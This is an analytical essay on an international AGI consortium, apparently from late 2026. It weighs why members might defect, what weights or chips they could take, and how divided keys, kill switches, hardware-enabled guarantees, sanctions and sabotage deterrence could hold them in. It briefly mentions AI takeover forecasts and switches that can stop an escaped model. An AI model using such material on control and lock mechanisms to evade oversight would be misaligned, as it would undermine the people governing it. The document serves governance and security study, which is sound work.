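Members will restrain themselves only if they believe the danger is real, but some leaders speak mainly about winning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. They argue that such a race could end with nobody in control of the AI, and that China does not yet seem determined to join it.

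Experts also disagree about the risk. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Under the condition in the previous section, a member with a 50% chance of winning a prize worth three times as much as staying would stay only if it put the risk above a third, so a leader who accepted the typical researcher's estimate would not be deterred.

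The consortium member that worries least about a catastrophe is the most likely to defect. If each of nine governments independently had a 10% chance of dismissing the danger, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The members' views would probably be more alike than this assumes, because they would see the same test results and accidents in the shared cluster. That could make joint ownership safer than an agreement between rivals who study the danger separately, as long as the results were alarming enough to persuade the doubters.

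Believing in the danger may not be enough either. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Yet the accord their companies signed that month set no limit on the speed of development. This roughly fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where everyone prefers to slow down but nobody wants to do it alone.

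A leader might also accept that the danger is real but trust its own scientists to handle it. That could be wishful thinking, but it is more reasonable for a member with a long lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *μ*, up to total safety. Between bitter enemies, with *μ* at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2, and a lead of 0.9 gives 0.9. A member that broke away with a small advantage would have to hurry, and the danger might well deter it, but a host that seized the shared cluster and left its partners without chips would have time to be careful.

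## Which member would defect, and what could it take?

Some consortium members would be far more tempted to defect than others, depending on what they could take and whether they had the means to use it.

### What a defector could carry off

The model weights are the most portable asset a defecting member could take. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. A consortium member would have an advantage over an outside thief, because its own staff might already be inside the data centre.

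A thief who copies a model gets only the current version, which is soon outdated. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyberattack tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Someone who stole Opus 4.6 when it was new would have had an advantage on those tasks for about four months.

Running the stolen copy also costs money. AI companies increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if this continues, a thief who used the model as widely as its owner would pay far more to run it than the theft had saved in training. If training cost $1 billion and running the model at full scale cost $9 billion, for example, the theft would save a tenth of the total. A spy agency that wanted the model for a few cyberattacks would need far fewer chips, so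 running costs protect the owner better against a commercial rival than against a spy agency.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty essay, Banerjee argues that a model's weights reveal its architecture but little else about how to build a better model. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, for instance by a factor of five. The thief would still need chips to test the ideas it generates. AI labs spend most of their computing power on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

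Research knowledge can stay useful for longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a better training method can improve every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a member with a tenth of its rivals' chips would need methods about two years ahead of theirs to make up the difference. A defector would start with no such lead, because its former partners would know most of the same methods. After the split, whoever had more chips could test more new ideas.

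This knowledge mostly leaves with people. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak attackers could exploit human sources, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to slip out in a casual conversation. A project can show each researcher only part of the work, which limits what any member's staff could take home. But that would also hide much of the work from the partners who are supposed to supervise it.

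### A host, a second power and a small shareholder

In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would host half of the project's chips. If the other eight founders split the rest equally, the United States would have eight times as many as each of them. Epoch AI doubts that a lab can make up for a tenfold gap by copying methods, hiring researchers and training on a rival's answers. Training on the answers helps most, and might make the gap several times smaller. But even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

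Together, the eight partners would have as many of the project's chips as the United States. Outside the project they would be much weaker, because the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity.

The host would still lack its partners' engineers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that when Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the order covered any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". A host could use a similar order to lock foreign staff out of a joint cluster, but it might disrupt its own work. Anthropic shut the models off for all customers to be sure of complying, and *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return only on 1 July.

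A host that defected would also need new chips. The United States depends on ASML in the Netherlands and the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan, though Forethought notes that this could change once the country owned enough chips to develop AGI. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so a host without new supplies would soon fall behind unless its AI could improve quickly through better software alone.

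A second power is a member that could run a frontier project of its own. None of the eight smaller founders could, but China might, and MacAskill would encourage it to join later. China has its own laboratories, engineers and chips, so it could use copied weights or methods almost immediately. It would have no shared equipment to seize, because all the data centres would be in founding countries. Its main problem would be a shortage of computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Defecting could help China catch up, but it would need many more chips to take the lead and keep it.

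The smaller founders could act as a second power if they stayed together. European governments negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc to get better terms, and Forethought recommends that America's partners form a coalition before they approach Washington. Staying together would be difficult in a crisis, when eight governments would have to agree within days.

Each of them is a small shareholder with almost no chance of winning a race alone, but it could still sell what it had. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model's weights, but doubts they are worth much when open models are only a few months behind. If the project cost $500 billion, as Leicht's planned one would, a founder with just under 2% of the equity would have invested about $9 billion. Its government would be foolish to risk that stake for $100 million, but a corrupt official might not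 be, because the official would get the money while the country lost the stake.

A small member could do more harm by leaking research to a country with enough chips to use it. The recipient would get most of the benefit, so leaking makes sense mainly for a member that wants a patron or wants to keep one partner from winning.

A member could also withhold something the others need. The Netherlands would have far more influence through ASML than through its shares. MacAskill's list of threats includes refusing to supply chipmaking machines, selling them to China instead, and forbidding citizens to work on American AI projects. Stopping exports would count as defection only if the treaty required them. A ban on working abroad might be hard to enforce, because researchers tend to go where the pay is better and there are more chips. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000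 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

The table compares the three positions. The break-even chance comes from the earlier calculation in which the winner takes everything, staying is worth a member's share of the equity, and the risk of a shared catastrophe is 10%.

| Member | What it could take | What it would still lack | Break-even chance of winning | Its likely chance |
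|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, with 52% | Half the chips, the weights if they are readable, most of the staff | Foreign engineers and new chipmaking machines | 58% | High, especially close to AGI |
| China, if it bought the whole 23% on sale | Weights, methods and its own staff | Enough chips to stay ahead | 26% | Uncertain, and better for catching up than for leading |
| A small founder, with about 2% | A few per cent of the chips, some weights and methods | Chips, power, operators and continued research | 2% | Close to zero alone |

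### Why MacAskill worries most about the United States

MacAskill proposed his kill switches and divided weights with the United States in mind, though he concedes in a note on Forethought's newsletter that the country might plausibly refuse the switches. His other security measures are mostly meant to keep non-members out. Focusing on the United States seems right, since no other founder could take so much equipment and also have the companies to run it. The United States was in a similar position in 1946, when it had the bomb plants at home and stopped cooperating with Britain.

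One could reply that the United States would get most of what it wanted by staying. It would control most decisions, its partners would share the cost, and it would get new chips first. It could also recruit foreign researchers who might not want to help build a purely American AGI. Forethought presents the plan to Washington as a way to entrench American dominance. Taking everything would less than double the American share, which is why the break-even chance in the table is so high.

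This reply is convincing while AGI is far away. Once AI could do the research and the data centres were full, shared costs and foreign talent would matter much less. The less a leading project relies on outsiders during an intelligence explosion, the more powerful it becomes relative to the rest of the world, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. MacAskill himself separates two cases. If American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or flight, sharing the cost is a strong reason to cooperate. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will give up much more to get what they want. He thinks the first case is more likely, but that an international project is more likely in the second.

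Whether the United States would defect also depends on what its president wants. The draft treaty would let members set limits on the AI's goals, for example so that it could not be loyal to one country or one person. A president who wanted prosperity and security could accept such limits, but one who wanted an AI that obeyed only them would get very little from a majority of the shares. MacAskill thinks such ambitions are unusual among democratic leaders, but one such president in office at the wrong time could be enough to make the country defect.

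### Why a weaker state would join and stay

Weak states would join mainly because they fear being left out. If the United States built AGI alone, other countries would have little control over it and get a small share of the benefits, and at worst they could lose all their power.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht describes a less dramatic version of the same fate. The 193 countries without a frontier AI developer might keep getting richer, but so much more slowly than the leaders that they would have almost nothing to bargain with. Anthropic's first list of approved Mythos users included no foreign firms or governments, and by late May a few American firms had been using the model for two months. One such delay in access does little damage, but Leicht worries about a permanent one, particularly in cyberattacks and financial trading, where anything worse than the opponent's AI may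 not be good enough.

Leicht assumes that AI progress will continue and that American developers will receive most of the gains, so the essay is better evidence of how much exclusion would hurt under those conditions than of how likely those conditions are. If rivals keep catching up within months, as they have so far, being shut out will hurt less.

Leicht also recommends an alternative to a consortium, in which countries offer American companies sites, electricity and money for data centres in return for access to the models that run there. He thinks Washington would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose working chips. A small founder might lawfully leave the consortium to make a similar deal. If it stayed, hosting some of the shared chips would give it the same kind of protection, but probably not much, because the United States could lose 6% of the project's computing power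 and still have most of the world's chips.

Fear of exclusion gives a member good reason to stay in the consortium, but also a reason to copy the weights secretly. The copy could keep AI running in the country's hospitals, companies and cyber defences for some months after a partner cut it off, though it would not win the country a race. For a small member with a few thousand chips, defecting for this kind of insurance seems more likely than defecting to get ahead.

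### The splitting argument

Weaker members should also ask what would happen to them if their own side won. Davidson raises this concern in Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Imagine 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form such a group at all.

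If a bare majority split off each time, the group would shrink from 26 to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Each of the original 100 would have a 2% chance of ending up with half of everything, and the other 98 would get nothing. The average share would still be 1%, the same as at the start, so anyone who dislikes risk should refuse to take part.

Foresight might not protect the first members to be dropped, though. Suppose nobody will join a group that is going to split again. Two people are safe together because neither is a majority, but three are not, because two of them can drop the third. Four are safe, because any three who broke away would soon become two, and nobody wants to risk being the one they drop. The same reasoning makes groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 safe. So 64 of the 100 could leave the other 36 behind and trust each other, and eight of nine equal founders could safely expel the ninth.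 Real countries differ in size and misjudge each other, so the exact numbers mean little. But a member cannot assume that its partners' fear of being next will protect it.

Davidson gives four reasons why a bloc might outgrow the rest despite the danger. The simplest is that its members accept the risk, as people who stage a coup do even though it makes another coup more likely. This is plausible for leaders who are confident they will survive, but it gives the other members no reason to feel safe.

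A shared ideology could also hold the bloc together. Democracies might unite against authoritarian states, and no smaller group of them would have as strong a reason to exclude the rest. Davidson finds this argument especially compelling. The history of nuclear partnerships is less encouraging. China and the Soviet Union were both communist, yet they were fighting on their border ten years after the Soviets stopped helping China build the bomb. Nine democracies would probably get on better than China and the Soviet Union did, but each would still have voters who cared more about their own country than about the bloc.

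Members might instead use AI to make binding promises never to split. This would fully answer the objection if it worked, but nobody has built such a system, and it would have to bind the member best able to break it.

The other reason Davidson finds especially compelling is that the winner might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its own economy from breaking away. This is right, but a consortium has no government above its members that could prevent such a split. If the United States came to produce about 70% of world output, as Davidson thinks possible, it could outgrow all its partners without their help, and it would have no reason to fear being left behind next.

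## Which technical locks still work when the prize is very large?

A consortium can discourage defection by punishing members that try it, or by using technical locks to make the attempt fail. Punishments have to grow with the prize to remain a deterrent, but a perfect lock would work for a prize of any size because members would gain nothing by trying. Real locks sometimes fail, so the size of the prize still matters, but much less than it does with punishments.

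In the earlier notation, defection is worthwhile when *p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *S*. Suppose staying (*S*) is worth 10. The table shows the most that partners can let a failed defector keep (*L*) without making defection worthwhile. A negative number means the defector must end up with less than nothing, for instance through sanctions.

| Value of a successful defection (*W*) | *L* if half of all attempts succeed | *L* if one attempt in 100 succeeds |
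|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 100 | −80 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | −980 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −9,980 | −91 |

If the prize is 100 and a member has even odds of breaking the lock, deterring an attempt would take a punishment that few consortia could carry out. If the lock fails only once in 100 attempts, the partners can instead take away about a tenth of the member's benefits. With a prize of 10,000, they would need a severe punishment even with that lock.

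A member might also pay to defeat a lock. If this costs *K* and is certain to work, the member gains by defecting when *W* − *K* is greater than *S*. A lock that costs 500 to defeat would deter defection for a prize of 100, but not for a prize of 1,000 if *S* is below 500. It therefore matters whom each lock stops, who could remove it, and at what cost.

### Dividing the weights

In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders, or two thirds, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible".

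The mathematics of dividing a secret is well established. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) describes the usual method, in which any *k* of *n* holders can restore the secret. In the simplest case, any two holders can do so. To hide the number 7, someone draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives three people one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One person cannot, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

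For a threshold of six, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = secret + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve and therefore the secret, but five leave every possible secret equally likely, provided that the computer works with remainders after division by a large prime number. Neither more computing power nor a better AI would help five founders recover the secret, because their shares do not contain the missing information. Each share is as long as the secret, so the project would presumably encrypt the weights with a short key and divide only the key. Security would then also depend on the encryption.

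The choice of threshold involves a trade-off.

| Founders needed to open the weights | Founders needed to block | Shares the project can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of six shares would partly make up for the lack of a founders' test in the draft treaty, because the United States could not supply five partners' shares even if it had two thirds of the votes.

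Six of the nine founders could still conspire to steal the weights. If each leader independently had a 20% chance of authoritarian leanings, as in MacAskill and Hadshar's model, there would be a 0.3% chance that at least six had them and a 9% chance that at least four did, which is enough to stop the others from opening the weights. A higher threshold would make theft less likely, but it would also let fewer founders block the rest.

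The main weakness of a divided key is that ordinary chips can compute only with readable weights, so the key protects a stored copy much better than a model in daily use. A host that took over a data centre while the readable weights were still in memory would not need anyone's share of the key. New models are also readable on the chips that train them.

Some researchers have tried to keep a model divided while it runs, an approach that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls shared model governance. *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) proposes giving each server only some of the model's layers and passing the work from one server to the next. If at least one operator stays honest, the others cannot assemble the whole model from their pieces. But a member that held most of the layers might be able to retrain the rest, and how much that would cost is an open question.

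Members could also compute on the shares themselves. According to *NOMAI* (2026), holders can add two numbers that have been split into shares without contacting each other. Multiplying them doubles the degree of the curve, and the holders then have to work together to reduce it. With a threshold of six, the curve for a product has degree 10 and takes 11 points to determine, but there are only nine founders, so they could use this method with a threshold of five at most. Other methods allow higher thresholds but need more work, and a large model does an enormous number of multiplications for each word it writes. For now, the six-of-nine rule is much more practical for storing weights than for using them.

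### Shutdown switches held by every founder

MacAskill would also give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. A host could still take the chips, but the other members could disable them as long as the switches worked. The switches can also stop a model that has escaped control. The host is best placed to remove the switches, because the equipment is on its territory.

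A switch can stop the chips when it receives an order or when a licence expires. The licence is sturdier because the partners can stop the chips by not renewing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that puts thousands of small circuits on each chip, each of which blocks an essential function when its licence expires. A milder version would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance.

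If any founder could stop the whole project, a country with 2% of the equity could do so as easily as the United States. It could threaten a shutdown to get more money or better terms, a tactic economists call hold-up. Suppose each founder has a 2% chance per year of using its switch for a bad reason or by mistake. The chance that at least one of the nine does so is 17% a year. It would fall to about 1% if two founders had to act together, and to less than one in 50,000 if four did. These figures assume that founders act independently, which they might not do in a crisis. Four governments would also take longer than one to respond to a real seizure. A treaty could let any one founder stop the chips for a few days but require four to keep them off.

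The most dangerous misuse of chip licensing would come from a defector. Aarne and Petrie warn that a member that had bypassed the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to renew their licences. That would increase the defector's lead.

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states will not accept foreigners being able to turn off their computers. American lawmakers have been wary of it too. The draft of the Chip Security Act examined in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* contains no mandatory kill switch and bans features that could disable a chip without due process. However, Reuters reported in 2025 that Congressman Bill Foster was planning a bill that would track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up.

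### Spreading the data centres

Spreading the data centres across countries limits how much one host can seize. In MacAskill's design, if the United States seized the data centres it hosts, the other eight founders would still have half the chips. They could also open a stored copy of the weights without the United States, because that would take only six shares. The joint project could then continue, but not if everything were in one country or if the threshold were nine shares.

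How much this helps depends on the size of the prize. With the same 10% risk of catastrophe as before, lowering a host's chance of winning from 80% to 50% raises the prize at which defection pays from 1.4 to 2.2. If each of the nine members hosted an equal share of the chips and had a proportional 11% chance of winning, that threshold would be 10. The United States would have a better chance than 11% because it has so many chips outside the project. Spreading the chips therefore protects the partners only if the project has a large number of chips compared with what its largest member owns separately.

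Running the whole model in nine countries also makes the weights harder to protect, because every data centre needs a copy and each of the nine hosts could take one. The project could avoid this by running different parts of a model in different countries. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) on chips spread across continents and joined by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, and doing the same with them would probably be slow.

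Once the sites are built, no member can quickly undo their spread. But a simple majority might be enough to decide where later sites go, and the United States would have that majority by itself.

### What a hardware-enabled guarantee does

Hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to protect the weights and enforce limits while the chips are working. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt weights before they leave the enclosure so that only other approved devices can read them. This would fill the gap in the divided-key scheme, because the weights would be readable only inside sealed devices.

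A limit on training runs, such as the 10²⁷ operations in "Intelsat for AGI", could work like this:

1. Each guarantee processor records how much computing its chip does and signs the record with a secret key.
2. The processors in a cluster combine their records into one statement, for example that a run used fewer than 10²⁷ operations. The statement reveals nothing else about the model.
3. If the members have agreed to enforce the limit, the chips stop when they reach it unless enough states have signed an approval.
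4. If someone tries to open an enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. It can also disable the chip permanently.

Members change the rules by signing an update together. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every state in a small group of major powers to sign. This keeps a majority from writing rules against one member, but the rules can then be only as strict as the least worried member will accept. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months. If no new one has arrived by then, the chips stop working or fall back to a basic list of permitted uses.

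If renewing the existing rules also required every signature, any one member could make demands by threatening to shut down the whole project. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring fewer signatures for renewals, such as a majority. If only one were required, a host could use its own signature to renew the licences of chips it had seized. With nine founders and a requirement of five signatures, a host would need four other founders to sign to keep seized chips running, and five founders would have to refuse before everyone's chips stopped.

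Members would also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that one group of countries could design the enclosures for chips that another group hosts, which would give the designers a strong incentive to make them secure. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Such checks are better at enforcing a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips, than at protecting model weights, which a single compromised device might be enough to leak.

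### How much of this exists in late 2026

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely. In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware. Inspections of data centres are possible now, and software that checks a chip's location is nearly ready. On-chip limits on computing, off-switches and guarantee processors still need research. Ansari calls the joint approval of training runs speculative and finds no prototype.

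Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in guarantees would displace older chips at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. For work starting at the beginning of 2027, that means between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster but probably less secure.

Companies do use software that reports where chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates chips' locations partly from signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). That is roughly half a percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How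 to Catch a GPU*).

Congress may soon require something similar. In November it was considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's March 2026 version would also accept periodic audits in place of tracking.

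These measures help the United States watch chips abroad. A consortium whose partners worry most about the United States needs measures that help those partners watch chips in the United States. Many devices run only firmware, their lowest-level software, that the manufacturer has signed, and the leading manufacturer is subject to American law as an American company. Partners could hardly rely on a lock if the host government had jurisdiction over the company that held the signing key.

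### Checking the rules or building them in

Hardware-enabled guarantees can support agreements that only verify compliance or agreements that also enforce it. With verification only, the chips provide proof of how members have used them, but each member can still break the rules and leave its partners to respond. With enforcement, the chips block forbidden work, and no government can change that alone.

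Enforcement prevents more than verification because a new president could not abandon the rules overnight, and a member with its own chip factories could escape them only gradually, by making chips without the device. An agreement that relies only on verification could collapse within days, because members could use all their chips in a race. Enforcement rules are harder to write, however, because a chip can count operations but usually cannot detect whether someone will use an answer to cure a disease or cause an outbreak. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest combining the two, with chips blocking the most dangerous training runs and members verifying the safety tests on the rest.

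The drawback of enforcement is that a member who got round it could race while its partners' chips were still bound by the old rules. That member might also refuse to sign the update that would lift those rules. Suppose this gave it a 90% chance of winning, compared with 50% under an agreement where everyone could respond at once. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, defecting would then be worthwhile for any prize above 1.2 instead of 2.2. The member would first have to find a way round the rules, but it could keep looking in secret for years with little downside. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they do not find plausible at present.

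That conclusion applies to two blocs that each have plenty of chips. Partners in a joint cluster might have too few left to race after an American seizure, so they have more reason to want limits built into the chips on American soil, and less to lose if their own chips are slow to unlock. Enforcement looks better for a consortium with one dominant host than between rivals, as long as the host cannot block the updates for everyone else.

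Neither kind of agreement covers a secret project on chips outside the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden computing power the weakest point of proposed AI treaties. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, and Leicht thinks a frontier project needs more than 500 times that much power. A member could therefore hardly hide a full rival to the joint cluster, but it could much more easily hide enough chips to run a stolen model.

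### When the host has the chips

The hardest case for every device described here is physical possession by a determined state, which has laboratories and specialists and can work without interruption after a seizure. As far as is publicly known, the locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe never faced this test.

Ansari argues that designers should aim for chips that show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. That standard is sensible against a member that wants to cheat and stay in the consortium, but it does nothing against a host that has openly seized a data centre and no longer cares what inspectors find. Petrie and Aarne say that evidence is enough for verification, but that a binding promise about future use needs a device that disables the chip before an attacker gets control.

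Even a lock that eventually fails may protect the weights for long enough. If it held for a year, a copied model would probably be out of date by then, since open models have recently trailed the frontier by well under a year. Chips keep their value longer. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an old generation remains useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears, so a year's delay would deprive the host of only about a quarter to a third of that time. During an intelligence explosion, a year's delay could be decisive, but only if the partners had chips of their own to use in the meantime.

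| Lock | Whom it stops | Who could undo it | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided key to stored weights | Any five founders | Six founders together | Denies success |
| Data centres in several countries | A small host, and the United States in part | Members voting to build elsewhere | Denies the whole cluster |
| Weights readable only inside sealed chips | Staff and most hosts | A state that could defeat the devices | Buys time |
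| Licences that expire | A host that seizes chips | The same state, or enough founders to renew | Buys time |
| Location checks and inspections | Nobody directly | A host that expels the inspectors | Gives warning |

The divided key is the only lock that works equally well however large the prize is, but it protects weights only while nobody is using them. Spreading the data centres across countries is the best protection for the chips, because a host cannot use its own laws or police to seize equipment in another country. MacAskill's design puts half the chips in the United States, which gives up much of that protection against the member that most needs restraining.

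## Can punishment or a better share keep a member in?

Most locks only delay a host that has seized the chips, so partners also need to make defection less attractive. They can make a defector worse off through penalties, sanctions or attacks, or they can make staying worth more.

A punishment has to arrive before the defector gains a decisive lead. Suppose staying is worth 10, a successful defection is worth 100, and a penalty does no harm once the defector has that lead. If the partners are 90% likely to act in time, a penalty of 100 cancels the expected gain from defecting. If they are only 10% likely to act in time, the penalty has to be 900.

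### Treaty penalties

A treaty can take away a defector's votes and profits or order it to pay compensation, but somebody has to impose the penalty. In MacAskill's draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI", enforcement is a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes, and the United States would start with at least 52%. Unless the treaty barred an accused member from voting, the United States could block any penalty against itself.

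Legal disputes between states are also slow. France and Iran took 12 years to settle their dispute over Eurodif, while measured leads in AI have lasted months.

Penalties work faster when the partners already hold the defector's property. France could keep Iran's billion dollars because Iran had lent the money before the two countries fell out. A consortium could copy this by having each member deposit assets with the others and lose them if it seized the cluster. If the United States owned 52% of the venture and could be sure of taking all of it, a deposit worth 48% of the venture would cancel the gain. For a venture as expensive as Leicht's $500 billion laboratory, that would be $240 billion, which Congress would be very unlikely to send abroad. If AGI then made the venture worth ten times as much, the deposit would have to be ten times as large too.

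### Loss of trade, markets and supplies

A general trade embargo would deter the small founders much more than it would deter the United States. The Netherlands or South Korea would be in serious trouble without American trade. In Davidson's example, the United States would still have more than half of the world's remaining output if all trade ended.

Narrower sanctions might do more. Sytsma tested two kinds in the RAND model of self-reinforcing growth, using the 2,024 runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower. Sytsma reran each one from the point when the leader's income reached five times the follower's, with a policy against the leader in place until year 20.

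One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and slows the building of its data centres. The other, "ecosystem containment", restricts the leader's markets, for instance through procurement rules and technical standards that keep its AI out of other countries. The table shows how many of the hundredfold gaps each policy prevented, and how long it delayed the others on average.

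| Policy | Prevented, no intelligence explosion | Delay if not prevented | Prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Delay if not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong denial | 92.8% | 6.9 years | 11.5% | 1.3 years |
| Medium denial | 67.5% | 4.9 years | 6.2% | 0.9 years |
| Weak denial | 30.1% | 2.6 years | 3.0% | 0.4 years |
| Strong containment | 19.3% | 1.3 years | 0.8% | 0.1 years |

Cutting off supplies worked far better than closing markets, which is good news for partners such as the Netherlands and Japan that the chip industry depends on. But the 93% comes from only about 80 runs. Across all 1,942 runs that included an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about 15% of the hundredfold gaps.

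Denial does so badly against an explosion partly because Sytsma assumed it would have a limited effect. The strong version lowers *a*, the rate at which a technology lead feeds itself, by 0.06, which stops the feedback when *a* is 0.05 but not when it is 0.3. The runs used values up to 0.5. A harsher policy than those modeled might work better.

Starting denial earlier also helps. In runs with an explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began while the leader's advantage was still small. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. Waiting for a fivefold gap would be late for a consortium, because the partners would by then have a fifth of the defector's income. To act sooner, they would have to impose costly sanctions while the lead still looked temporary. An open seizure might unite them quickly enough, but a secret parallel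 project probably would not.

Sanctions are also weaker in practice than in the model for two other reasons. The leader in the model never retaliates, but the United States could withhold software, chips or military protection from countries that sanctioned it. A ban on new chips also wouldn't stop the defector from running the ones it had seized. If it could reach an intelligence explosion with those within a year, its partners' control of future supplies would take effect too late to prevent it.

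### Threatening to disable the project

An attack could stop a project much sooner than sanctions could. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a theory of deterrence based on this possibility, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The theory is that if one great power tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would know this and so have less reason to try. The rivals would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

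The name MAIM recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation after an attack. In MAIM, states act before the project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a victim may not know who attacked it and that retaliation is less reliable than with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, since a sabotaged project fails whether or not its owner knows who did it.

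Sabotage lowers *p*, the chance that a defection succeeds, while wider hostilities reduce what the defector has left afterwards. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the first as deterrence by denial and the second as deterrence by punishment. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to lead to war, but only if the saboteur can make the defection nearly certain to fail.

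A state cannot stop a project it does not know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that poor visibility undermines the whole deterrence scheme. MIRI adds that the reasoning is circular, because the threat of attack is supposed to persuade rivals to allow inspections, but a state needs inspections to tell when to carry out the threat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites research by Coe and Vaynman that finds arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets.

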